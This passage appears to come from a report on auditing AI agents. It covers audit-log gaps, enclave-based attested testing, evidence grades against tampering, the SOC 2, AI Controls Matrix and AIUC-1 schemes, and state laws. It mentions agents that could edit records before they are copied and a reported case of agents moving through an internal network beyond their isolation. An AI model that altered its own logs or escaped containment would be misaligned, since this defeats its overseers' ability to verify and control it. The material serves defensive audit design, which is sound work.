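Microsoft 365 Copilot, a larger product, had a similar fault. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, the security researcher Zack Korman reported that people could use Copilot to read and summarise files without creating entries in the audit log. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a narrower fault, in which the log recorded the interaction but not the file's name. An auditor could detect the first fault by counting entries, but not the second. Microsoft reportedly fixed the problem on 17 August 2025 and chose not to notify customers. A hash chain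 would have protected the logs against undetected changes, but the information in them would still have been incomplete.

The auditor needs a record from another source to find missing entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proposes that a company name its sources before anyone reads them. The company's claim has to state the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

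Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm that claims "a person approves every external email". The auditor narrows the claim to emails with attachments in March and asks for the agent's own log, the approvals on a separate authorisation server, and the deliveries on the mail gateway. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window and the gateway shows the delivery, but the authorisation server has no approval. If the server's log is complete for that period, this single email contradicts the claim. For another email, the server's log is missing because of a storage migration, so the auditor cannot decide either way.

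Supporting the claim takes much more evidence than contradicting it, because the auditor has to show that the records captured every email in scope and that each email complied. Zhao and colleagues distinguish "contradicted" from "undecidable", whereas NIST's "other than satisfied" covers both. A company should respond to a contradicted claim by changing its control and to an undecidable one by changing its records.

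The bank can confirm every payment that went through, but the blocked Harlow payment needs a different second source because the request never reached the bank. *Hearsay* (2026) describes a suitable one, a ledger of everything that passes between the language model and the software around it. A separate process writes the ledger and stores it where that software cannot change it. A program then checks the ledger and the software's own log against each other. A proposed payment that appears only in the ledger shows that the log has omitted something, while a blocked payment that appears only in the log may have been invented.

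*Hearsay* uses a program for this comparison because examiners did no better when given the ledger along with the software's own log. Much of what they cited from the ledger was the agent's own statements. The ledger can prove that the agent made a statement, but not that the statement was true.

### Attestable Audits: testing inside protected hardware

Even a complete log may come from software that differs from the version the company showed the auditor. Attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign a statement that identifies the software it loaded. Some processors can do this for a program running in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area of memory that the computer's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or change.

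Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves when a model's developer and its auditor do not trust each other. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions in case the developer trains on them. Their protocol has four main steps:

1. An enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that links the key to that software.
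2. The developer and the auditor each check the statement. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and data.
3. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result with a second signed statement.
4. When users later talk to the model, another enclave loads it and stops if its hash differs from the tested one. Each reply comes with a statement linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the test result.

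The second statement is meant to bind the hash of the model, the hashes of the test code and data, the identity of the enclave's software, and the result. A developer could not then submit a safer model for the test or improve the score afterwards without breaking the link. However, the pseudocode omits the result from the values signed at this step. This is probably a mistake, since the text includes it, but an auditor should check the signed values in any real implementation.

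The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The researchers compressed the model to fit in the enclave's memory and gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests. The table compares the compressed model in the enclave with the same model on an ordinary processor and the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for language models.

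| Measure | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to exam questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself barely affected the scores, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences between the first two columns to randomness in the model's replies. The toxicity rates in the table differ by only three replies out of 500. The exam score is lower than on the GPU because the model was compressed and given less room for text.

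The enclave's stated overhead is 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure matches the comparison with an ordinary processor. The enclave cost $5.80 and the GPU $0.12, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times with GPUs that support enclaves.

Testing a compressed model also limits what the result can prove. The protocol allows a company to test the compressed version and offer customers the full model, with a signed statement that the compressed version was made from it. That statement does not show that the two behave alike, and their exam scores differed by 7.5 percentage points. An auditor would need to compare them separately before applying the test result to the full model.

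An attested benchmark can prove that a refusal rate is genuine, but the rate still measures the model's behaviour rather than the payment gate's. The same method could cover a direct control test, with the gate's program, its rule file and the auditor's forbidden requests loaded into an enclave. The slowness would matter much less, because comparing two account numbers takes far less computing than running a language model. The auditor would then have evidence about the tested copy. To extend that evidence to live payments, the company would have to run the live gate in an enclave too and show that its program and rules have the same hashes as the tested copy's.

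### Evidence grades 0 to 3

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by the strongest adversary whose tampering would still be detectable. AS 1105's general ranking of sources does not specify an adversary, which makes it harder to apply when a skilled engineer or the agent itself may try to alter a record.

| Grade | Evidence | Tampering that could still go unnoticed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent changes it | The assistant's message that it paid nobody |
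| 1 | Logs that the operator or provider controls | The operator, host or provider changes them | The gate's log on the company's server |
| 2 | Signed logs whose codes an outside witness holds | The provider invents an entry before committing it | The gate's log with every code deposited outside |
| 3 | Records made inside attested hardware | Someone breaks the enclave or its maker's signing system | A log from a gate that runs in an enclave |

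A record's grade depends on more than who supplies it. METR got its copy of the agents' message board from OpenAI, but the copy would probably be grade 0 because agents could have edited the board before it was copied.

An audit conclusion takes the lowest evidence grade among the records it depends on. If the gate's log is grade 3 but the supplier file's change history is an editable spreadsheet, the conclusion about payments is grade 1 at best. The company would gain more by protecting the spreadsheet than by improving the gate's log.

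A company may meet legal requirements for logging and still be at grade 1. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the article does not require tampering with the records to be detectable.

They also calculate what share of faults different audits would find and report. In one case, an internal team checks the provider's logs with a second agent built on the same model family as the first. The team would find and report 5.9% of the faults in two categories and none in the other two. An external firm that uses a different vendor's model, a fixed rule checker and attested records would find and report at least 77.3% of the faults in every category.

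These figures come from a formula with assumed inputs, not from real audits. The 5.9% is the product of a 9.9% chance that the second agent catches a fault and a 60% chance that the team reports it. Other plausible inputs give results from 2.0% to 15.7%, and a different reading of the external firm's tools lowers that firm's figure from 77.3% to 45.8%. The zeros come from assuming that faults such as a rewritten log leave no trace in grade 1 evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting the results as expected detection rates. The formula also gives grade 3 no advantage over grade 2, because none of its four fault categories involves inventing a record before committing it.

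### Declared scope

A record can resist every kind of tampering in the table and still mislead, because it covers less than its reader assumes. Ghanem and Al-Bander take their example from Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a company that sells verification infrastructure. Certisyn kept a register of 3,413 public web addresses and hashed what each one returned, but its software stopped reading after 8,388,608 bytes. In 74 cases, the response reached exactly that limit, so the page may have continued beyond it. Each of those hashes was correct for the bytes the software had read. Even if the company had signed the hash, deposited it with a witness and produced it inside an enclave, it would still have been evidence about only those bytes.

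Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require every important record to carry a declared scope, separate from its grade. The declaration states whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it excludes and why. If a record lacks one, the auditor can draw conclusions only about what the record actually observed. For an export of the gate's log, the declaration might look like this:

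| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finished? | Yes. The export ended at entry 61,204, which was the latest entry when the export began |
| Population | Every payment request that reached the gate from 1 January to 30 September 2026 |
| Excluded | Requests on 3 June between 09:10 and 13:25, when the log was unavailable; payments that clerks made on the bank's website, which do not pass through the gate |

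Without the first line, the auditor might not notice that the export tool stops at 50,000 rows. From the last line, the auditor knows to look elsewhere for the clerks' payments and to find out whether the assistant could pay anyone during those four hours in June.

The declaration is also a claim by the company, so the auditor has to test it. The auditor can count the rows in the export, compare the first and last entries with the live log, and look for payments on the bank's statement during the June outage. An exclusion that nobody knew about, such as the missing file names in Copilot's log, would not appear in the declaration, so comparing the log with a second source remains the better way to find such exclusions.

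### Hardware makers, private data and useless controls

A common objection to attestation is that it only moves trust from the company to someone else. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, everyone has to trust AWS, which designed the enclaves and ran the computers. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves from several makers. Running the audit on hardware from different makers would let each party choose which result to believe, but it would also give an attacker more places to steal the model or the test questions.

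The objection is correct, but moving trust can still be useful. The accounts company's engineers can rewrite the payment log and may have a motive to do so, whereas the processor maker has little interest in whether Harlow got paid. Attestation is less helpful if the dispute is with the processor maker. For signed logs, the auditor should find out who holds the signing key and get the key for checking signatures from an independent source. If the auditor accepts whatever key comes with the log, an engineer could rewrite the log and sign it with a new key.

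Detailed logs also collect private data, and a log that nobody can delete from may keep it for years. Storing hashes instead of the data helps, but Beshane warns that it does not hide values that are easy to guess. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities, so a computer could hash them all and find the match. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system that runs on a separate machine from the agent, encrypts the sensitive content and can erase it later. Its chain covers the decisions and hashes of the content, so an auditor can still verify the chain after the erasure. The auditor can confirm that the gate blocked a payment but may be unable to check whether it was right to do so. The company should therefore keep the content until the audit is over. Ghanem and Al-Bander also recommend protecting only the records that conclusions depend on, instead of everything the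 agent does.

The third objection is the hardest to answer with better records. Suppose the payment gate compares only the supplier's name, not the account number. It runs in an enclave, saves each decision before it acts, and deposits every code with an outside witness. When the fake invoice arrives, the gate allows the payment because the name is Harlow's, and the log records this accurately. Ghanem and Al-Bander say a badly designed audit with a high grade produces "well-attested irrelevance". The auditor would have excellent evidence that the control operated as specified all year, but would have to submit a payment with the wrong account number to find out that its design does not protect the money.

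## What SOC 2, the AI Controls Matrix, AIUC-1 and state laws ask auditors to check

Most customers of an AI product can't test its payment gate themselves, so they ask the vendor for a report or certificate and rely on someone else's tests. Suppose the accounts company starts selling its assistant to other businesses, and a buyer wants proof that the assistant cannot make an unauthorised payment. The company could offer a SOC 2 report, an assessment against the AI Controls Matrix or an AIUC-1 certificate. Under any of the three, an auditor could test the gate directly, but could also reach a favourable result with weaker evidence.

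### SOC 2: the company writes the control

An accounting firm carries out a SOC 2 examination under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company describes its system and controls, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls meet the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add the others.

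SOC 2's criteria are general. Among the security criteria, CC6.3 comes closest to covering unauthorised agent actions. Under it, a company grants and removes access according to roles and the system's design, with least privilege in mind. CC7.2 covers monitoring for anomalies, and CC8.1 covers the approval and testing of changes. The AICPA wrote neither the 2017 criteria nor the 2022 revisions to their explanatory points with AI agents in mind. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a review by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, also places agent-specific risks such as prompt injection outside SOC 2's scope.

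An auditor can still test the payment gate under these criteria if the company lists it as a control. The accounts company might write, "The payment gate blocks any transfer to an account outside the supplier file," which would give the auditor a precise claim to test. But if the company instead wrote, "Only authorised users and service accounts can reach the payment system," the auditor could test that claim by checking who holds the bank credentials. The assistant is supposed to have access through the gate, so this control would pass even if the gate's account check had been off since March.

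The processing integrity category covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, which fits the buyer's worry about payments fairly well. A company can leave this category out and still get a clean report on security.

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. For example, an engineer left the payment rule in "record only" mode for nineteen days. A Type 1 report dated a month later would not cover those days. A Type 2 report for the year could reveal the lapse, but only if the auditor examined the history of the setting.

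The most useful part of a Type 2 report for the buyer is the description of each test. "Inspected the rule file and noted that the account check was enabled" is evidence about a setting, while "Submitted a payment to an unlisted account and observed that the gate blocked it" is evidence of enforcement. Both entries might end with "no exceptions noted". The auditor can also find exceptions and still give a clean overall opinion, so the buyer has to read the test results as well as the opinion.

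Auditors choose their own procedures, and one who understands AI agents can ask for much more than the criteria mention. For the accounts assistant, the auditor could request:

- the list of tools the assistant can call, and the credentials behind each one
- the live rule file, with every change made during the period
- the gate's log, to compare with the bank's list of transfers
- the results of forbidden payments submitted straight to the gate
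- the dates on which the company or its supplier changed the model

Another auditor could examine the same product without requesting most of this evidence, so the buyer can't infer from the SOC 2 label that anybody tested the gate.

SOC 2 reports also commonly exclude two kinds of controls. The first is a supplier's own controls, which the company can carve out of the report. If another firm hosts the gate, the buyer may need a second report. The second is controls that customers have to operate themselves, which the report lists. If the assistant has no daily payment limit until the customer sets one, the report can be accurate about the vendor while the customer's assistant has no limit.

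### The AI Controls Matrix: one control, two roles

The Cloud Security Alliance, a US non-profit that publishes and promotes its own security frameworks, addresses this problem in control AIS-11 of its AI Controls Matrix, version 1.1. The control's full text is "Establish security boundaries for agents." The auditing guidelines give the detail, which depends on the company's role. An application provider builds a product around a model, as the accounts company does, while a model provider develops or trains the model.

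When auditing an application provider, the auditor requests a list of the agent's roles, the actions it may take and the APIs it can call (the interfaces through which programs use other software). The auditor then verifies the "technical enforcement of agent boundaries", such as containers or filters placed in front of the APIs. The auditor also reviews defences against prompt manipulation, looks for unauthorised actions in the logs, and checks that violations lead to an investigation. For sensitive actions, the auditor checks whether users must confirm each step or can override the agent.

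Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers the same control for companies that make the models. The auditor evaluates the model's internal safety mechanisms, such as refusals and output filtering, as the "first line of security boundary enforcement". The other steps concern the model's documentation, the monitoring of its use, and what the provider learns from that monitoring. None of them involves a gate that blocks an action after the model proposes it.

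The division of work is reasonable, because a model provider often doesn't know which tools its customers will connect. But an AIS-11 result can now refer to two very different findings. The accounts company's model supplier could meet AIS-11 largely because its model refuses well. If the company gave the buyer that result as proof that its assistant had security boundaries, the buyer would actually be getting the result of a refusal test. Anyone who receives an AIS-11 result should find out which set of guidelines the auditor used.

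Even the application provider's version does not specify how to verify the control. "Verify" could mean reading the container's settings or running a program inside the container to try to get out. The Alliance tells auditors to apply professional judgement and adapt the procedures, so a buyer has to look at the auditor's working method to see which was done.

The log inspection will find only the actions the software recorded, so for the accounts assistant the search should start from the bank's statement.

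AIS-13, the matrix's control on sandboxing (running tools or code in an isolated environment), is much more specific about tests. For an application provider, the auditor first obtains an inventory of the AI tools and plug-ins, then checks it against other sources, including interface documentation and data-flow diagrams, which is a good way to find tools the company forgot to list. The auditor then picks a representative sample based on risk and reviews evidence of boundary tests. The Cloud Security Alliance lists penetration tests, attempts to gain extra privileges and attempts to move from one system to another.

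Reviewing somebody else's penetration test provides weaker evidence than running one, especially if the tester worked for the company, but it is still evidence of enforcement because the tester tried to cross the boundary. Sampling is more problematic. If the assistant has 12 tools and the auditor tests four at random, the auditor has a two in three chance of missing a single tool with a broken gate. Testing all 12 would probably take little longer. The Alliance's risk ranking makes the most dangerous tools more likely to be tested, provided that the company has ranked them correctly.

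The model provider's version of AIS-13 lists containment tests together with jailbreak and prompt-injection tests as evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance wants auditors to judge the "quality and coverage" of this testing, but a provider could have many jailbreak results and very little on whether its code interpreter stays contained. An auditor should reach one conclusion on containment and a separate one on resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection.

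One assessment can also use another as evidence. To check whether a model provider has been independently assessed, the auditor obtains its SOC 2 Type 2 report, if it has one, and any certificates for information security or AI management. A buyer who receives both an AI Controls Matrix assessment and a SOC 2 report may therefore be seeing the same tests reported twice. The original test descriptions would show whether this has happened.

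### AIUC-1: requirements for configuration and logs

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents. AIUC attached the standard's text for 15 July 2026 to its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent that month to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC discloses there that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance.

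Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a vendor of customer-service agents, describes the certification process as scoping, evidence collection, technical testing and a final audit report. The standard itself divides each requirement's contents into "shoulds" and "mays". These are the parts that matter most for unauthorised actions:

| Requirement | Among the "shoulds" | Among the "mays" |
|---|---|---|
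| B001, adversarial tests | Tests at least every quarter, with remediation of the findings | Joining these tests to the company's wider security tests |
| B006, unauthorised agent actions | Technical limits on the systems an agent can reach; alerts when it exceeds its boundaries | Sandboxes; a check of each tool call against policy before it runs |
| D003, unsafe tool calls | Approved tools only; validation of each call's details; rate limits and transaction caps; monitoring and logs | Human approval of sensitive actions |
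| D004, third-party tests of tool calls | Tests by qualified outsiders at least every quarter | None |
| E015, logs | Inputs, processing steps and outputs; limits on access to the logs | Full records of tool calls and approvals; tamper-evident logs |

The "should" items in AIUC's evidence list do not seem to be optional. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a copy of one entry from that list, marks D004 as mandatory and its "should" items as core. AIUC describes the human approval listed under D003 as a supplemental control. A company can apparently get a certificate without meeting any of the "may" items.

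The accounts company's account check would fit under D003 because it validates a call's details before the payment runs. A much weaker check that only confirms the account number has eight digits would also fit, but it would let the Harlow payment through. The text of D003 doesn't specify which check the company needs, so the buyer should ask to see the rule the company's check applies.

It is odder that AIUC-1 lists full records of tool calls and approvals only as a "may", along with logs that reveal deletions and reordering. A certified company might therefore keep an editable log like the one that could not be used to prove whether the gate blocked Harlow's payment. Yet in its response, AIUC argues that banks should not treat an AI model's written reasoning as an authoritative account of what the system did. It recommends recording tool calls with their details and results, the permissions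 used, the gate's decisions, and human approvals. This advice is sound and applies unchanged to the accounts assistant.

### How far an AIUC-1 certificate rests on observed behaviour

In its response, AIUC uses the hypothetical example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The implementation evidence is the settings that authorise and validate tool calls, the transaction limits and the log of calls. An independent tester then attempts unauthorised actions, access to restricted data and decisions outside the agent's scope. The report lists the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repairs and the remaining risk, and the bank decides whether to accept that risk.

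An auditor of the accounts assistant could adopt this order almost unchanged. Its weakness is that the word "attempts" is ambiguous. The tester could ask the agent for the refund, which tests the gate only if the model complies, or submit the refund call straight to the gate. B001's examples of adversarial tests include "simulated malicious tool invocations", which could describe the second method, but also jailbreaks and prompt injection. D004 prescribes neither method.

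myctrl.tools lists what a D004 report typically has to contain: the risks tested, the method, the findings, and the company's progress in fixing them. A buyer should be able to tell from the method how many forbidden calls reached the gate. If the report gives only the number of prompts, the buyer can ask for the other figure.

Sensiba, an audit firm that AIUC has provisionally accredited, says that certification involves thousands of adversarial prompts and a review of production code, configuration and logs. The firm has an interest in promoting the scheme, but the combination is good if auditors carry it out as described. The prompts alone would test the gate less than their number suggests, because a prompt tests it only if it leads the model to propose a forbidden action. If 1% of 5,000 prompts did so, only 50 would test the gate.

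The review of configuration and logs therefore gives stronger evidence on this control, while the prompts are useful for measuring the assistant's overall behavior. For other requirements, a certificate depends much more on the model. Third parties test for harmful, out-of-scope and invented answers, where the reply itself is the problem. For catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, the only evidence marked "should" is the model developer's own test results. The company that built the agent is not required to block or monitor such misuse. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the tests for safety and for harm to society, because documents alone can satisfy some of these requirements.

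A control can fail unnoticed between quarterly tests. Suppose a test takes one day in each 91-day quarter and an engineer switches the gate to "record only" for nineteen days. If the outage occurs at a random time, there is about a 21% chance that the test falls during the outage. Even then, the testers will notice only if a forbidden call reaches the gate. A continuous record of the gate's settings would reveal every such outage and cost less than more frequent tests.

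The standard also requires approval for important changes, including choosing a model, adding or removing guardrails, and making major changes to the instructions. For changes not on this list, AIUC gives a 10% shift in evaluation results as an example of an important change. That threshold can be too loose for refusals. If the model's refusal rate falls from 99% to 90%, the score has dropped by less than 10%, but the share of malicious invoices that reach the gate has risen tenfold. The company would do better to set the threshold on the failure rate.

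### Who writes the standard and who tests against it

Under AIUC-1, accredited auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical evaluations and issues the certificate. *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process from the perspective of Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited. AIUC's staff begin with a gap assessment and help the company fix what is missing. They then run the technical evaluation, and the auditor performs the final audit. Most organisations take four to eight weeks.

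AIUC therefore helps prepare a product that it later tests and certifies. An accounting firm that helped a client build its controls would normally be barred from giving an opinion on them, because it would be judging its own work. Using a separate auditor limits this problem, but that auditor needs accreditation from AIUC to keep doing these audits. Certifiers for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, answer to outside accreditation bodies instead.

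Zeltser adds that the vendor chooses the auditor and decides what the audit covers. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor can choose which agent to certify, with which tools and data. But AIUC's response to the FSB proposes a definition of the term for the FSB's glossary. A broader definition would not solve the problem by itself, but a certificate that named the agent, the model version and every connected tool would make a narrow scope easy to see.

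AIUC's insurance business could make its certification either more lenient or stricter. Zack Korman, the researcher who reported the gap in Copilot's audit log, has argued that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step, since it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid for their own ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear losses on agents they certified too easily.

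The founders' point has some force, but only for losses that the insurance covers. An insurer that excludes fraud by outsiders has little to lose from a gate that pays thieves. The policy's exclusions, and any limits AIUC places on cover for a particular agent, would show a buyer where AIUC expects losses, which is better evidence than a general statement about incentives.

The Cloud Security Alliance is not a neutral judge of AIUC-1 either. Sensiba names it among the organisations that helped develop the standard, and it republished Sigman's article on its website. These ties don't make the controls bad, but they do mean that endorsements from AIUC, the Alliance and the accredited auditors shouldn't count as three independent opinions.

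Government agencies also published joint guidance on agentic AI in May 2026 that is relevant to agents' permissions and logs. An auditor can use such guidance as a source of tests, especially when a company lists few controls of its own. It differs from a certification scheme because a buyer can't tell who checked a company's claim that it "follows the guidance."

### What state laws require of frontier developers

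A company that builds the most advanced models faces different questions from the accounts company, because the harm may be far larger and the control may protect a test environment that customers never see.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

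SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor. A developer could accurately describe its use of outsiders even if it used very few. The law still helps auditors because it turns vague assurances into dated, public claims and forbids materially false statements about whether the developer follows its framework. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

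Illinois SB 315 gives auditors a role in overseeing frontier developers. How much such an audit can prove about security depends on the question the auditor must answer. Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will review every alert about an isolation failure. At OpenAI in June 2026, staff investigated an alert about agents moving through the internal network and let the test continue. An auditor asked only whether staff had reviewed the alert would answer yes, and would report that the response failed to contain the agents only if asked about containment.

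A compliance audit can also share the framework's weaknesses. If the developer promises in its framework to run a refusal test before each release, the auditor may correctly conclude that it kept the promise without obtaining any evidence about isolation, permissions or monitoring. To give an opinion on whether the safeguards work, the auditor needs separate criteria, such as "no program in the test environment can reach an outside server", and enough access to test whether they are met.

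California has a second set of rules that is closer to an ordinary security audit. California Privacy Protection Agency regulations, in force since January 2026, require certain businesses that handle large amounts of personal information to complete annual cybersecurity audits. The largest must certify completion of their first audit by April 2028, and smaller ones follow in 2029 and 2030. The auditor may be an employee but must be independent of the work under audit.

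These rules are unusually explicit that findings must rest on specific evidence, such as documents, sampling, tests and interviews, and cannot rest primarily on management's assertions. A presentation by the security team would therefore not be enough, though an auditor could still choose documents over tests. The rules cover only the security of personal information. If the accounts company met the size limits, they would apply to a leak of its customer records but not to a payment to a false supplier.

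### Internal auditors and the age of evidence

Frontier developers can also create an internal audit team that reports to the board instead of to the engineers. The team can be made up of employees, outside specialists led by an employee, or staff from an outside firm. Its main advantage is access, since an internal auditor can return to the same system every month, while an outside evaluator may have only a few days and whatever data the developer supplies.

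Such a team could use four broad kinds of information. The last column lists requests for each kind, using the example of an isolated test environment like the one that failed at OpenAI.

| Information | Examples | Request about isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Governance frameworks, safety policies, organisation charts | Who can stop a test, and who can overrule that person |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documents, control designs | The network design, including every service that agents share |
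| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records, internal test results | Each isolation alert, with the reason for stopping or continuing the test |
| Technical | Model evaluations, logs, monitoring systems, code, infrastructure | Live network settings, firewall records and planned attempts to connect outside |

The first two rows can show that the developer designed a control, but an auditor usually needs the other two to find out whether it worked. Within the technical row, a model evaluation and a firewall record are evidence of different things, so an auditor should not accept one in place of the other.

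Assurance from model tests generally goes out of date faster than assurance from system controls, because every new model requires a new refusal test. An internal team must therefore repeat its model tests more often than its tests of a payment gate whose rules and data stay the same.

An annual audit cycle would be too slow for some controls. Evidence about a gate becomes worthless as soon as an engineer switches the gate off. Isolation that depends on nobody finding a flaw in a shared service becomes less secure as models get better at finding flaws, even if the service never changes. The auditor could monitor settings continuously, repeat connection tests before each major model run, and review policies and responsibilities annually.

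AIUC recommends a similar approach to banks. It lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including those to models, tools, permissions, approval thresholds and the threat environment. The bank then repeats only the affected tests, provided it can show that the rest of the system hasn't changed. Without reliable change records, the bank cannot know which old results remain valid and may have to repeat the whole audit.

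### Payment, access and publication

In SOC 2 and AIUC-1 audits, the company being audited usually chooses and pays its auditor. Zeltser worries that audit firms compete for repeat business, and writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Refusing payment removes one incentive but may leave others. METR, for example, reviewed the July incident without a fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Paying auditors from a common fund, or having someone other than the company choose them, would more directly reduce the incentive to please the company, though someone would still have to decide which auditors were competent.

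Auditors' access is also disputed, because developers have legitimate secrets. A payment auditor needs the gate's rules and logs but rarely needs the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An auditor checking isolation may need administrator control of a copy of the test environment, as well as records that would help a real intruder. The developer can reasonably supervise that work or keep the data on its own premises. If the developer also chooses which records the auditor sees, the auditor should state that limit in the conclusion. AIUC suggests that banks unable to get evidence from their suppliers could use outside assessors, since a qualified assessor may be able to obtain it.

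AIUC warns that a small number of assurance providers or test methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". The warning also applies to AIUC. If its quarterly tests all miss the same way to bypass a gate, hundreds of certified agents could have the same undetected weakness.

The third dispute is over how much the public gets to read. SOC 2 reports normally go only to customers and others with enough knowledge to use them, often under a confidentiality agreement. Under California's privacy rules, a business certifies to the state that it completed its audit but keeps the audit report. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without exposing those secrets or details. AIUC-1's requirement B003 calls for companies to limit what they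 disclose about their systems.

Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the accounts company's $10,000 approval threshold would help a thief stay below it. But the company could, without helping an attacker much, publish the date of the test, the version of the gate, the number of forbidden requests that reached it, the number it blocked, and whether the auditor or the company ran the tests. A buyer would learn more from those facts than from a certificate that doesn't describe the work.

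The table compares the schemes on the control that the buyer cares about.

| Scheme | Does it require a test of enforcement? | What else can count as evidence | What the buyer should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | No direct test is specified; it covers design on one date | Policies, interviews and inspected settings | The exact wording of the control |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Tests of operation are required, but a direct test of an agent's gate is not | Inspected settings, samples of approvals and change records | The test description and any exceptions |
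| AI Controls Matrix, application provider | Yes, auditors verify technical enforcement, but the method is open | Lists of permitted actions, prompt defences, logs and earlier penetration tests | Whether the auditor tried a forbidden action |
| AI Controls Matrix, model provider | Not for AIS-11; sandbox tests come under AIS-13 | Refusals, output filters and model documentation | Separate evidence from the company that built the product |
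| AIUC-1 | Yes, third parties test tool calls every quarter, but not necessarily at the gate | Configuration, logs, policies and the assistant's responses to attacks | The number of forbidden calls that reached the gate |
| California SB 53 | No | The developer's published framework and its account of outside evaluations | The evaluators' scope and their own findings |
| California privacy audit rules | Evidence beyond management's word is required, but the auditor chooses the procedures | Documents, samples, tests and interviews | The tests behind each finding, if the business will share them |

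## A worked audit file for one AI assistant, layer by layer

An auditor's file for the accounts assistant needs a separate entry for each layer, because the company makes a different claim about each one. The example below is fictional, including its dates, version numbers and results. It covers 1 January to 30 September 2026, and the auditor ran most of the direct tests in July.

### Four judgements instead of one score

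A company can build a control well and test it badly, or test it thoroughly and find it broken. A single score hides the difference. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, keep four judgements apart. Their method is for AI assistants built into operating systems, but it suits the accounts assistant too:

- control maturity, from 0 (evidence shows that the control is absent) to 3 (the company enforces it, and tests confirm that it works)
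- evidence strength, from E1 (a written policy) through E2 (a design or setting open to inspection) and E3 (a record of the control running, or a completed test of limited scope) to E4 (tests that include forbidden requests, state their coverage and uncertainty, and cover later changes)
- test outcome, such as pass, fail or inconclusive
- claim status, meaning what the auditor can now conclude about the company's claim

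The first two are linked, because a control needs at least E2 evidence to reach level 2 and E4 evidence to reach level 3. The E grades differ from Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades, which depend on who could alter a record unnoticed. An auditor needs both, since a thorough test is little use if developers can edit its results.

When evidence is missing, Chung and Badhe mark the claim "undetermined" instead of scoring it zero. In their example, a meeting assistant must not use certain private emails, and twelve test runs give it 48 opportunities to use them. Even if it never does, they call the result inconclusive unless the testers set the coverage beforehand and repeated the tests after changes. The accounts company's auditor therefore wrote down every request and its expected result before testing began.

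### Input layer: a pass with four weeks of records missing

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Only documents the user may read enter the model's context |
| Control and owner | Access check in the records system; head of records |
| Version | 3.1, but unknown from 4 to 31 May |
| Direct control test | 14 July: 50 requests using five staff roles and ten coded documents; 22 permitted, 28 forbidden |
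| Population and sample | 34,900 questions on the chat server's list; random sample of 60 |
| Result | All 50 requests as expected; 54 sampled questions used only permitted documents |
| Exceptions | No context log for the other six questions, all from 4 to 31 May |
| Declared scope | Staff questions in the chat window; excludes injected instructions in permitted documents |
| Conclusion | Supported for 1 January to 3 May and 1 June to 30 September; undetermined for 4 to 31 May |

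The company replaced a server in May and lost 28 days of both the context log and the settings history. The auditor noticed because the sample came from the chat server's list of questions, not from the context log.

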